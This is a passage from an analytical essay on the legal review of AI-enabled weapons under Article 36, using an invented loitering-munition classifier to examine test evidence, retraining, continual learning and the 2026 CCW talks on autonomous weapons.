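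A state must not use a weapon if its use would be unlawful in all circumstances. If its use would be unlawful only in some, the state has to work out which ones and restrict the weapon's use. The reviewer therefore has to predict how the weapon will behave. For an artillery shell, the reviewer can work from its range, the size of the explosion and how far shells usually land from the aiming point. For a munition with a learned classifier, the reviewer also needs to know when the classifier will make mistakes such as identifying a bus as a tank, which even its developers cannot fully predict.

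### Who reviews weapons

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but far fewer seem to carry out reviews. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to do so. Also in 2019, the ICRC gave the same figure for states known to have a formal review procedure, and wrote that more than 100 states had developed or acquired weapons in the previous year. The true number could be higher, because states usually keep their reviews secret.

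Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether reviews work. Article 36 (2016), a campaign group named after the rule, pointed to a lack of evidence that national reviews had kept states from adopting problematic weapons. That is only weak evidence that reviews fail, since a government that rejected a weapon might never announce the decision.

Among states outside the Protocol, only Israel and the United States are known to review weapons. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, the unwritten law that arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe they must. Israel calls reviews the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful weapons, but does not accept a legal duty to conduct them. Buchan argues that both countries have a narrower duty anyway, because the Geneva Conventions require states to "ensure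 respect" for international humanitarian law. On this argument, a state must review a weapon before fielding it, but need not start as early as Article 36 requires or consider other branches of law such as human rights.

### What counts as a new weapon

The ICRC says that a state should review any weapon it plans to acquire for the first time, even if the weapon is not a new invention, and review it again after any modification that alters its functions. Buchan adds that a state must repeat the review if its legal obligations change, for example when it joins another treaty.

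The state's review covers the classifier inside the munition. The Netherlands and Switzerland, in a joint paper that Buchan cites, say that a reviewer must consider a targeting sensor along with the missile that depends on it. An army that bought an approved munition and fitted a different classifier would therefore have to review the combination.

Reviewers assess the normal or expected use of a weapon and need not consider every possible misuse. A soldier can shoot a prisoner with a rifle, but that does not make the rifle unlawful. This standard appears in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand 2006), the ICRC's main guidance for reviewers. In 2019, The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* mentioned a forthcoming update, but the ICRC's website still offered the 2006 edition in August 2026.

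### Reviewing a loitering munition

Suppose the contractor offers an army its loitering munition, which contains the vehicle classifier. A government lawyer reviews it with help from engineers. Article 36 prescribes no method, but the lawyer must at least describe the weapon, define its expected use, read the test evidence, apply the law and decide on conditions.

The description begins with range, fuel, warhead and cameras, which the engineers can measure. The lawyer also needs to know which vehicles the munition will attack. She could read the permitted speeds and trajectories for an older air defence weapon, but for this munition she can read only that the contractor trained it to recognise military vehicles. She therefore knows the aim of the training but not the rule it produced.

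Even what the classifier is trained to do may conflict with the law. The law protects army ambulances, while a farm lorry full of ammunition may be a lawful target. If the contractor told its labellers to mark every vehicle in army colours as "military", a weapon whose classifier learned this rule perfectly would attack ambulances. The lawyer can find this mistake by reading the labelling instructions, if the contractor lets her see them.

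Suppliers may not want to share such material. Under the 2006 guide, a state buying a weapon must conduct its own review and cannot simply rely on the opinion of the seller or another state. Article 36 places duties on states but gives the lawyer no right to search a company's files, so her government has to secure access in the contract before it pays. At a March 2026 event listed by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute similarly described procurement as the stage at which states conduct legal reviews and specify how people and machines will work together. Besides the labelling instructions, the lawyer will want to know where the photographs came from, which trials went badly, and how many versions the contractor tried before choosing this one. If it tried 50 versions at one site and kept the best, that version's score there is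 partly luck.

Next, the lawyer defines the expected use. The army might plan to use the munition against armoured columns in open country, in summer, on flights of up to 40 minutes. For an artillery shell, this description would probably cover everything that matters, because the same physics applies elsewhere. With the classifier, nobody knows in advance which details matter. If it relies on convoy formation to recognise targets, the lawyer needs to know whether aid agencies also drive in convoy, but she has no particular reason to ask.

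A weapons review should also treat attempts to deceive the munition as part of its expected use. Buchan gives the example of someone altering a school bus so that a system classifies it as a military transport vehicle. Such deception differs from misuse by the army's own soldiers, and reviewers can expect an enemy to try it. An earlier version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, listed jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, along with "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

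The lawyer then turns to the test evidence. Suppose that, in trials, the munition attacked 60 of every 100 military vehicles it encountered in clear weather in open country, and 2 of every 1,000 civilian ones. How often it will attack civilians in use depends on the traffic. If it meets vehicles in random order, the share of its attacks aimed at civilian vehicles is:

c × C / (c × C + m × M)

M and C are the numbers of military and civilian vehicles in the area, and m and c are the chances that the munition attacks a military or civilian vehicle it meets. With 15 civilian vehicles for every military one, the civilian share of attacks in clear, open country is 0.002 × 15 / (0.002 × 15 + 0.60), or about 5 per cent. The table shows invented results for other conditions.

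| Conditions | Attacks per 100 military vehicles | Attacks per 1,000 civilian vehicles | Share of attacks aimed at civilians, with 15 civilian vehicles per military one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open country, clear | 60 | 2 | 5% |
| Open country, rain | 45 | 6 | 17% |
| Town, clear | 50 | 10 | 23% |
| Dust storm | no trials | no trials | unknown |

A town would probably have more civilian traffic than this. With 100 civilian vehicles for every military one, two attacks in three would be on civilians.

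These figures are useful only if the chances in the second and third columns stay the same in a war, which the lawyer cannot check beforehand. An army can rely on good test results without a sound technical explanation if the trials were numerous and closely resembled real use, just as doctors use some drugs without knowing how they work. Buchan's warning that such results may be "more luck than judgement" is too harsh in those cases. An explanation would mainly help the lawyer judge whether the results would hold in other conditions.

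She can now apply the law, starting with treaties that ban or restrict this particular kind of weapon, as some do for landmines and blinding lasers. She finds none, so she turns to the general rules. The Protocol prohibits attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. An army can direct the munition at military vehicles fairly well in clear, open country, but not in a busy town. The Protocol gives no percentage at which a weapon becomes indiscriminate, so she has to judge the cases in between.

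How some rules apply depends on the circumstances of each attack. Proportionality, for example, forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Commanders usually apply this rule because they know the situation on the ground. But the commander who launches this munition does not know which vehicle it will hit. He has to weigh the harm that could result from hitting each vehicle it might attack over the next 40 minutes, including harm to people nearby, whom the classifier does not take into account. The ICRC says a reviewer must be satisfied that a weapon's design and use will not prevent commanders from making the judgements the law requires. For this munition, the reviewer must therefore predict what the commander will know as well as what the classifier will do.

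Finally, the lawyer can approve the munition with conditions. Buchan describes an unmanned vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist so that they use the vehicle only in the conditions where it is accurate. For the munition, the lawyer might require clear weather, open country, and no more than 15 civilian vehicles for every military one.

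A commander can check the weather and count the traffic, but he cannot check whether the vehicles look like those in the training photographs in every way that matters to the classifier. Suppose farmers start covering their loads with tarpaulins at harvest time, and this makes the munition ten times as likely to attack a civilian vehicle. A third of its attacks would then be on civilian vehicles, even though the commander had met every condition. The lawyer could have forbidden its use at harvest time only if someone had already noticed the problem with tarpaulins.

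Buchan puts the burden on technical experts to satisfy the reviewer that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may have to limit the system to defensive use or to stable surroundings, or require direct human control. If such limits are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may have to reject the weapon.

### Updates after approval

Once the munition is in service, the contractor will probably want to improve its classifier. The ICRC expects weapons with AI to need further reviews more often than others, because software is easier to change than hardware. States disagree about which changes require a further review. The British defence ministry said in 2016 that any change in a system's use or capability would lead to one. Buchan would require one only after a material change. In his examples, a state would need a further review if it modified a program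 that defends its computer network so that the program could pursue attackers into theirs, but not if it made a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel.

Both examples are easy because anyone can tell whether the system does something new. An army could easily miss a material change in a retrained classifier, because it still labels vehicles and its error rate may stay at 3 per cent even if it makes different mistakes. If the old and new versions each get 60 of the 2,000 held-out photographs wrong, they may fail on the same 60 and agree everywhere, or fail on entirely different ones and disagree on 120. The new version might label covered lorries correctly but mistake school buses for military vehicles. The conditions that the lawyer wrote for the old version would then protect people in lorries but not people in school buses.

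The army can easily find some of these changes by running both versions on every stored photograph and flight recording. The lawyer can then look at the vehicles whose labels changed and decide whether the munition needs new trials or new conditions. This tests for material change better than comparing error rates does, but it misses differences that appear only in unfamiliar scenes, where D'Amour's equally accurate image recognisers disagreed most.

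### Weapons that keep learning

The contractor could also let the munition's classifier keep learning during the war. The ICRC says this would in effect invalidate the earlier legal review as soon as troops started using the weapon. But Buchan thinks that even AI weapons do not need continuous review. Australia's official guide, which he cites, extends the review of autonomous weapons through their whole life.

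Many specialists in weapons law favour repeated reviews in the field. A state would approve the weapon for a limited set of situations, monitor it in use, and review it again at intervals. Reviewers could then examine behaviour the weapon had learned in real conditions, which they could not have seen in any earlier trial. This would also help commanders meet another duty under the Protocol, to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military.

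One legal objection to this is that Article 36 covers the period up to a weapon's adoption, because its purpose is to keep unlawful weapons off the battlefield. If a weapon learns something after adoption and lawyers examine it days later, it may already have attacked people in a way that nobody had reviewed.

Repeated reviews can still satisfy Article 36 if each one looks forward. The reviewers have to approve the weapon's present behaviour and everything it could reasonably learn before the next review. In symbols:

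reach(θ, T) ⊆ A

Every behaviour that the weapon could learn before its next review must be one that reviewers have already found lawful. This requirement can be written as reach(θ, T) ⊆ A, where θ is the classifier's current parameters, T is the time until the next review, reach(θ, T) is the set of behaviours that the weapon could have learned by then, and A is the set that reviewers have found lawful. Reviewers can meet the requirement by reviewing the weapon more often or by limiting how much it can learn.

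Limiting how far the parameters themselves can change would leave little room for learning. The simplest vehicle model, for example, is a weighted sum of 150,528 numbers. If learning can change every parameter by up to δ (delta), the total can change by up to 150,528 × δ. The model gave a picture of a tank a total of 3, which is certain to stay above zero only if δ is less than 3 / 150,528, or about 0.00002. That is 0.2 per cent of a typical parameter. Real learning would seldom push every parameter in the worst direction, but a reviewer who wanted a guarantee would have to allow for it.

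It is more practical to set fixed limits on what the learning component can do. A hand-written program could block every attack outside an approved area, or within 500 metres of a mapped hospital, whatever the classifier had learned. Reviewers could be confident about those limits, but they would still have to predict which vehicles the munition might learn to attack inside the area.

Some learning may not need a new review. For example, a weapon might learn to aim slightly ahead of a moving lorry, which helps it hit the same target without adding to the risk for civilians. But if it learns to attack lorries closer to civilians than the original reviewers assumed, the risk has changed and lawyers need to review it again. The lawyers therefore have to find out which kind of change has happened. A weapon that reports its own changes could help, although someone would have to decide in advance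 which changes it should report.

Reviewing a weapon that keeps learning is also hard in practice, because reviewers need access to it during a war and experts who understand its software. If a thousand munitions learn separately, there may be a thousand different weapons to review. An army could avoid this by collecting the data centrally, training one new version and reviewing it before sending it to every unit. It would then be reviewing ordinary updates. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) uses reviews of cyber weapons, which also change over time, as a guide to when a tool that learns should be reviewed again.

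### Do states review decision-support systems?

Article 36 covers "means" of warfare as well as weapons. Buchan uses a definition of means that includes equipment with a direct effect on a force's ability to attack. A program that processes information used to choose targets would therefore need a review, but one that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate would not.

Buchan applies this to three Israeli systems from the war in Gaza that began in 2023, relying on press and human rights reports. Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups, Gospel identifies buildings and other structures, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. In each case, people make the final decision to attack. Buchan considers all three means of warfare because they help people identify targets. He argues that a review of Where's Daddy? should warn commanders of the risk of excessive civilian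 harm and require a careful estimate before each attack. He adds that commanders should consider waiting until fewer civilians are present. He does not report whether Israel carried out such reviews.

The ICRC would also include some decision-support systems, those that form part of a weapon system or of how an army uses it. But according to Buchan, the United States reviews only "weapons or weapons systems", not means of warfare in general. He would count Israel's Iron Dome air defence as one weapon system because it runs without a break from detecting a rocket to intercepting it. A program that shows labels to an analyst does not run continuously from detection to attack. The contractor could therefore sell the same classifier in a munition, which American lawyers would review, and in an analyst's display, which they might not, although it would mislabel covered lorries in both.

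*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, which would largely close this gap. The distinction between advising and acting may also become harder to maintain. Revised American targeting doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it, according to a June 2026 Bloomberg report published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

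### The American directive

The Pentagon has a separate policy for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012. As of March 2026, the latest revision was from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023) applies throughout the department and requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force.

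All American weapons go through testing and management reviews. Army Recognition's *US DoD updates Autonomy in Weapons System directive* explains that senior officials must also review autonomous weapons before development and deployment, unless an exemption applies. The exemptions include some systems that defend bases or ships against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision. A munition that hunts for vehicles on its own would need the senior review. Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) adds that people who authorise or operate such weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war.

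These requirements give officials several chances to stop a bad weapon, but officials must still work out what to test. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive contains no specific testing protocols for AI. Officials can insist on realistic trials and still not know to include covered lorries. The executive branch can also change the directive without changing any treaty or statute.

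On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The requirements of 2023 may therefore have changed. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary with concerns about the risks of a rapid update. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if it sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as an opportunity to tighten definitions, since people often confuse autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous and operator-supervised ones. The definitions matter to manufacturers because they help determine which weapons need the senior review.

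An annual review could help keep the directive up to date with the technology, but revising it more often does not make a classifier's behaviour easier to predict. Shorter testing would leave reviewers with less evidence.

### What a review can still do

Buchan accepts that even working closely with technical experts may not show that an AI weapon can comply with the law. He still finds reviews useful because he sees them as a "dyadic process" in which reviewers share what they have learned with the commanders who will use the weapon. The lawyer reviewing the munition could give commanders the table of trial results as well as her verdict. A commander who reads that the munition had not been tested in dust storms could then hold it back when one approaches. Commanders could also report mistakes to the lawyer so that she can change the conditions, although this helps only after something has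 gone wrong.

Lawyers can do more if they join the project early. Article 36 applies from the study stage of a weapon, and Buchan says that the review at that stage can be fairly light. A lawyer who sees the labelling instructions before anyone labels the 20,000 photographs can ask for a third label for ambulances and other protected vehicles. After training, the same change would mean relabelling the photographs, training a new classifier and repeating the trials. She can also ask the engineers to include aid convoys in the munition's trials. Her legal knowledge helps her think of protected vehicles that an engineer might overlook, but it doesn't make her any more likely to think of tarpaulins.

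Governments have begun to compare how they review weapons. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) reports on an expert meeting that Australia convened in Geneva in March 2025 with the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security. It was the third in a series that began in Sydney in 2023. On the first day, government experts presented their countries' review practices, especially for autonomous and AI-enabled weapons. Participants also discussed work by the ICRC, civil society and academics to support national reviews.

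Documents that Buchan cites describe some of these practices. Australian reviewers can approve a weapon as generally lawful and attach "employment considerations" for its users. Britain reviews equipment itself even if another country's forces already use it. At the 2023 meeting, a number of participants wanted the users of autonomous weapons, and their legal advisers, to understand the conditions for which a reviewer had approved the weapons. The Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* lists themes that states had raised before the meeting, including the independence of reviewers and the modifications that require a new review. Sharing such practices could help the many states with no known review procedure, but participation is voluntary and does not require a state to publish any particular review.

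According to the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series*, states in a United Nations group on autonomous weapons agreed by consensus in 2023 that reviews should consider a weapon's technical performance, its intended use, and its possible tasks and types of targets. The guidance does not specify how much uncertainty the lawyer can accept.

Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, proposes a standard for weapons that keep learning. She rejects the assumption that more human control always means better compliance with the law, because a learning weapon might one day spare civilians more reliably than a person could. She adopts a test by the legal scholar Alan Schuller, under which the law requires no further human control while a weapon is in use if its compliance is reasonably predictable. Hua would go further when a weapon can be programmed to minimise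 civilian harm, and require its compliance to be as predictable as possible. The ICRC disagrees with her about human control, which it considers an inherent requirement of the law. Under either view, a reviewer would need test evidence that holds in new conditions, but the ICRC says that humanitarian law does not clearly set a minimum level of predictability.

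## How predictable must a weapon be?

Humanitarian law sets no maximum error rate for a weapon. The closest it comes is Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, which forbids indiscriminate attacks. These are attacks that strike military targets and civilians without distinction because the attacker does not direct them at a specific military objective, uses a weapon that he cannot direct at one, or uses a weapon whose effects he cannot limit as the Protocol requires.

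The rule's wording on effects covers weapons whose effects cannot be controlled, even when they are aimed accurately. A commander who accurately targets an enemy depot with fire in a crowded wooden town might still break the rule, because he cannot stop the fire from spreading.

The contractor's loitering munition has a small warhead that wrecks one vehicle and hurts people within a few metres, so the effects of its blast are easy to limit. It is harder to limit which vehicle it wrecks. If the choice of vehicle counts as one of the weapon's effects, as the ICRC appears to read the law, then the weapon's lawfulness depends heavily on the classifier. The ICRC said in Geneva in September 2026 that existing rules require users to anticipate, direct and limit the effects of their weapons in each attack, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026),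 an automatic transcript and not an official record. It added that the law does not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon itself, so the commander need not steer the munition.

The law does not require a commander to be right every time. At the same meeting, Singapore described the legal standard as "prospective and not of perfect prediction", and Britain pointed out that Article 57 of the Protocol requires judgements about expected effects and anticipated military advantage. A commander who shells a barracks and hits a bus that nobody could have foreseen has not broken the law for that reason alone. Governments disagree about how much a commander must be able to foresee before attacking.

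### The case for new rules and the case against

Since 2021 the ICRC has asked states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and restrictions on the rest. The basic reason, according to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), is that users probably will not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when or where.

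One of the restrictions proposed in the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) is that autonomous weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only because of how someone is using them. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries troops for a while but has gone back to carrying passengers by the time the weapon strikes. A classifier that works from a photograph could correctly label the bus a target in the morning and wrongly give it the same label in the afternoon, because the bus looks the same.

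Russia, the United States and some others think existing law is enough. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records Russia telling a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions. Russia accepted that people must control such weapons but wanted each state to choose how, and it argued that the weapons could reduce the harm done in war. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, the American delegate in Geneva wanted any text that restated a legal principle to state it correctly, and any text that went further to make that clear.

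There is some tension in the ICRC's position, because a new ban on unpredictable weapons may add little if the law already forbids attacks whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit. The ICRC answers that its proposed rules are partly new, and that a text which only repeated the old ones would lose practical safeguards for civilians. Austria answered at the preparatory meeting that without a common text, each country will interpret the law in its own way.

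Austria's point seems to me the better of the two reasons for having a text, because states usually keep their weapons reviews secret. Two governments could apply the same general rule to a munition that attacks civilian vehicles 5 per cent of the time, and one could accept it while the other rejected it, without either having to explain its decision. But a general rule has the advantage of covering weapons nobody had imagined when diplomats wrote it.

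### Four words in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 states parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a decision. In 2023 they told a group of governmental experts to work out elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether it would be binding. The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drafted a "rolling text" and revised it as the talks went on.

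The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 would prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons systems if their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. This wording is close to Article 51(4) but adds "anticipated". Under other provisions, states should ensure that the people responsible can "adequately" anticipate and control the effects, and that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during use. The text does not mention predictability, reliability, traceability or explainability.

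All four appeared in the draft report that the chair circulated in July 2026, and for two months delegations argued about them.

| Date | Ban on use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Requirements for how the weapon works |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | Included | States should test weapons and train users so that they understand the weapons' capabilities, limits and effects |
| 7 July 2026 | Included | Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability |
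| 3 September 2026 | Included | Predictability, reliability and traceability, with a weaker reference to explainability |
| Final report, September 2026 | Apparently included | References to all four terms removed; use and anticipated effects must be capable of being understood |

Much of the argument was about what the words meant. In the United Nations transcript of 2 September, Britain objected that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" had no distinct legal meaning. It took "traceable" to mean that someone can reconstruct where an AI system's data came from and how it reached an output, and thought "explainable" would cover that. Singapore noted that several delegations were still asking what standard of predictability the text required, and joined France and Australia in wanting to add "adequately" or "sufficiently" as a qualifier. Ukraine, which was fighting a war, wanted to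 keep predictability and reliability. Its delegate called the clause "ordinary common sense" and said any responsible user would want both qualities.

The next day the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not see these as agreed terms of humanitarian law, and he added clarifications to save the clause. According to the United Nations transcript, Peru praised the remaining requirements that afternoon, while Chile regretted that explainability no longer had the same standing as the others. The chair had already removed a different paragraph, on making, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law. He did so because some governments would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already had.

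The delegates' final meeting ran into the early hours of 5 September, but they stopped the clock so that they could officially adopt their report on the 4th. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version no longer mentioned predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The organisation blames Russia, the United States and other states for weakening the text, though it does not link any of them to the removal of these four words. Austria later complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

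The adopted report probably kept the ban based on effects. The July draft had placed this ban in paragraph 32. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye listed that paragraph, a few hours before the adoption, among the provisions it could accept as a statement of existing duties. The chair's summary a week later mentioned prohibitions and a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons "can be understood". UNODA lists the adopted report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

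Neither version contained a threshold, and "adequately predictable" would have left a government lawyer with much the same decision. But the deleted clause and the ban set different tests. According to the ICRC, the deleted clause required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. The ban applies to a weapon's effects in a particular attack. Suppose an army sends the munition into a stretch of desert where it has good evidence that there are only enemy tanks. Even if the classifier were erratic, the effects would be acceptable, because every vehicle it might pick is a lawful target. The deleted clause would still have required a dependable classifier.

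The wording about effects is arguably the better test for judging a single attack. The clause about functions would have been more useful during development, before anyone knows whether the weapon will be used in a desert or a town.

### The November conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference took up the report in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

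The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, which could be a binding protocol. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and repeated its call to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons.

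A month earlier, 163 states had voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for negotiations. That is more states than belong to the CCW, but a committee vote cannot override the CCW's consensus rule. States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did in the 1990s to ban anti-personnel mines. Russia calls other forums counterproductive, and a treaty would not bind the military powers that stayed out of it.

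Existing law applies in the meantime (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Anyone who thinks that law is sufficient, or that it needs a stricter rule about prediction, must account for the fact that the weapons and people armies already use are not fully predictable either.

### Shells scatter too

No gunner knows exactly where the next shell will land. Armies have used artillery for centuries despite this uncertainty, and lawyers do not regard it as unlawful in itself. It may seem unfair to demand more predictability from a munition with a classifier.

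The gunner does know how his shells scatter. Suppose that shells from a certain gun land long or short of the aiming point along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 metres, that each shell is dangerous within 50 metres, and that a clinic stands 200 metres beyond the target, in line with the gun. The chance that a shell lands far enough to endanger the clinic is:

P = 1 − Φ((D − r) / σ)

Here D is the distance from the aiming point to the clinic, r is the dangerous radius, σ (sigma) is the standard deviation, and Φ (phi) gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. With these figures, a shell endangers the clinic if it lands at least 150 metres long, which is three standard deviations and happens about once in 740 shells. If the gunner aims 50 metres shorter, it happens about once in 32,000.

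The commander firing shells cannot know which one will go astray, but he can make the clinic about 40 times safer by changing one number. The commander using the munition with a classifier has no comparable adjustment. The classifier may narrowly misclassify a lorry with a tarpaulin as military, but he cannot see how close the lorry is to the classifier's dividing line or move it further from that line.

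The gunner can also use his first shot to correct his second, for example if it lands 80 metres long. But seeing the munition's first strike destroy a tank gives him almost no information about what the next one will do to a covered lorry.

Even a shell can land far outside its expected spread if the charge is damp or someone mistypes a coordinate, and tests can measure a classifier's errors quite well in the conditions they have covered. An army needs to know roughly how a weapon's mistakes are distributed, though the objection is right that it need not foresee each one. It often lacks that knowledge when it uses the munition in a new place.

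There is a cleverer version of the objection. For a single launch, an unknown error rate may be no worse than a known one. Suppose one munition errs in exactly 1 per cent of attacks. For another, engineers think there is a 90 per cent chance that the rate is 0.1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it is 9.1 per cent. The average is:

0.90 × 0.001 + 0.10 × 0.091 = 0.01

So each munition has a 1 per cent chance of hitting the wrong vehicle on its next flight, and a commander who will launch only one has no reason to prefer either. Over 1,000 launches, however, the munition with the known rate will hit the wrong vehicle about 10 times, and very rarely more than 20. The other will probably do so about once, but there is a 10 per cent chance that it will do so about 91 times. These figures also depend on the engineers' odds, which may be little more than a guess for conditions that nobody has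 tested.

### Soldiers err as well

Soldiers sometimes shoot the wrong person because they are tired, frightened or badly informed. If an autonomous weapon made fewer mistakes than the soldiers it replaced, more civilians would die under a rule that barred it for being unpredictable. Russia's claim that autonomous weapons could reduce harm depends on an argument like this, and the claim deserves a proper answer.

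Take invented figures. In familiar conditions soldiers pick the wrong vehicle 5 times in 100 and the munition does so twice. In unfamiliar conditions both get worse, the soldiers to 20 in 100 and the munition to 50. If a share s of all attacks takes place in unfamiliar conditions, the munition makes fewer mistakes as long as:

0.02(1 − s) + 0.50s < 0.05(1 − s) + 0.20s

This works out to s below 1/11, so on this count the army should prefer the munition if fewer than one attack in 11 takes place in unfamiliar conditions, and the soldiers if more do. But testers can measure only the munition's 2 per cent with much confidence, and nobody can say before a war how common unfamiliar conditions will be. Armies don't have good figures for soldiers in combat either, so confident claims that people are safer have the same weakness.

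The law also treats soldiers and weapons differently, whatever their error rates. The December text states that humanitarian law places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not on machines. A soldier ordered to fire on a lorry has his own legal duty to stop if he sees children climbing out of it. A commander who launches the munition instead has to make that judgement in advance, for every vehicle it might find. A low error rate makes his task easier, but there is no longer a second person who could refuse to fire.

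### When every copy makes the same mistake

If 100 human operators each make one decision a day, and each errs 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, they will average one mistake a day. Replacing them with 100 copies of one classifier would give the same average if there were a 1 per cent chance each day that a shared fault made every copy wrong, and the copies otherwise made no mistakes.

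| On a given day | 100 independent operators | 100 copies with a common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of mistakes | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no mistakes | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of five or more | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 are wrong | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1% |

On most days the copies do better than the operators. But about three or four times a year, all 100 copies attack the wrong vehicle, a mistake the operators would not all make together even once in the lifetime of the universe.

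A general formula covers both groups and everything between them. If n decisions share an error probability that itself varies from day to day, the variance of the number of mistakes is:

n · m(1 − m) + n(n − 1) · V

Here m is the average error probability, and V is the variance of the error probability between days. For the operators, the probability is always 1 per cent, so V is zero and the total variance is 0.99. For the copies, it is zero on most days and 100 per cent on a few, so V is 0.0099 and the total variance is 99. The standard deviation, the square root of the total variance, is about 1 mistake for the operators and 10 for the copies. Because V is multiplied by n(n − 1), shared errors matter more as the army buys more munitions. Increasing n tenfold raises the standard deviation about threefold for independent operators and tenfold for the copies.

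Real munitions would fall somewhere in between. They fly over different roads and see different vehicles, so in ordinary conditions many of their errors would be unrelated. But the same things can cause all of them to fail, such as dust, harvest tarpaulins or a disguise that the enemy has discovered. If the weather changes along the whole front, they may all begin to fail that afternoon. People share weaknesses too, since a wrong entry in a list of targets can mislead every crew that uses it, and soldiers with the same training may fall for the same trick. The operators' errors are therefore less closely linked than the munitions' errors, but not independent.

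When copies fail together, they can do harm that the average leaves out, even though two fleets with the same average make the same number of mistaken strikes in the long run. A hospital that can treat the victims of one mistaken strike a day may be unable to treat the victims of 100 in an hour, and an enemy government may not believe that 100 simultaneous strikes on buses were an accident. Engineers can repair a common fault once for every weapon, but the repair comes after the strikes have happened.

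Copies also make poor checks on one another, because a second copy looking at the same picture would give the same answer. Their clean records can mislead too. If the operators and the copies each go 30 days without a mistake, the operators have passed 3,000 independent trials, but the copies have passed only about 30, one for each day's conditions. A general who reads "3,000 attacks, no errors" needs to know how many different conditions those attacks covered.

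One tool for this problem is a cap on the number of attacks a weapon may make on its own, although the negotiators discussed it mostly under other headings. The December text includes the number of attacks among the limits that states can use to control a weapon's effects. That reference was later removed, and on 1 September the ICRC and several states asked for it back. A cap on each weapon would still allow a large fleet to fail together, so the cap would have to apply to the combined attacks of all weapons running the same software.

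### Is reliability enough without an explanation?

Under the ICRC's formula, users should be able to explain a weapon's effects as well as predict them. One reply is that an army needs a weapon that works but doesn't need to know why it works. For example, gunners relied on printed range tables, which armies compiled largely by firing guns and measuring where the shells fell. A gunner could use the tables without knowing any aerodynamics.

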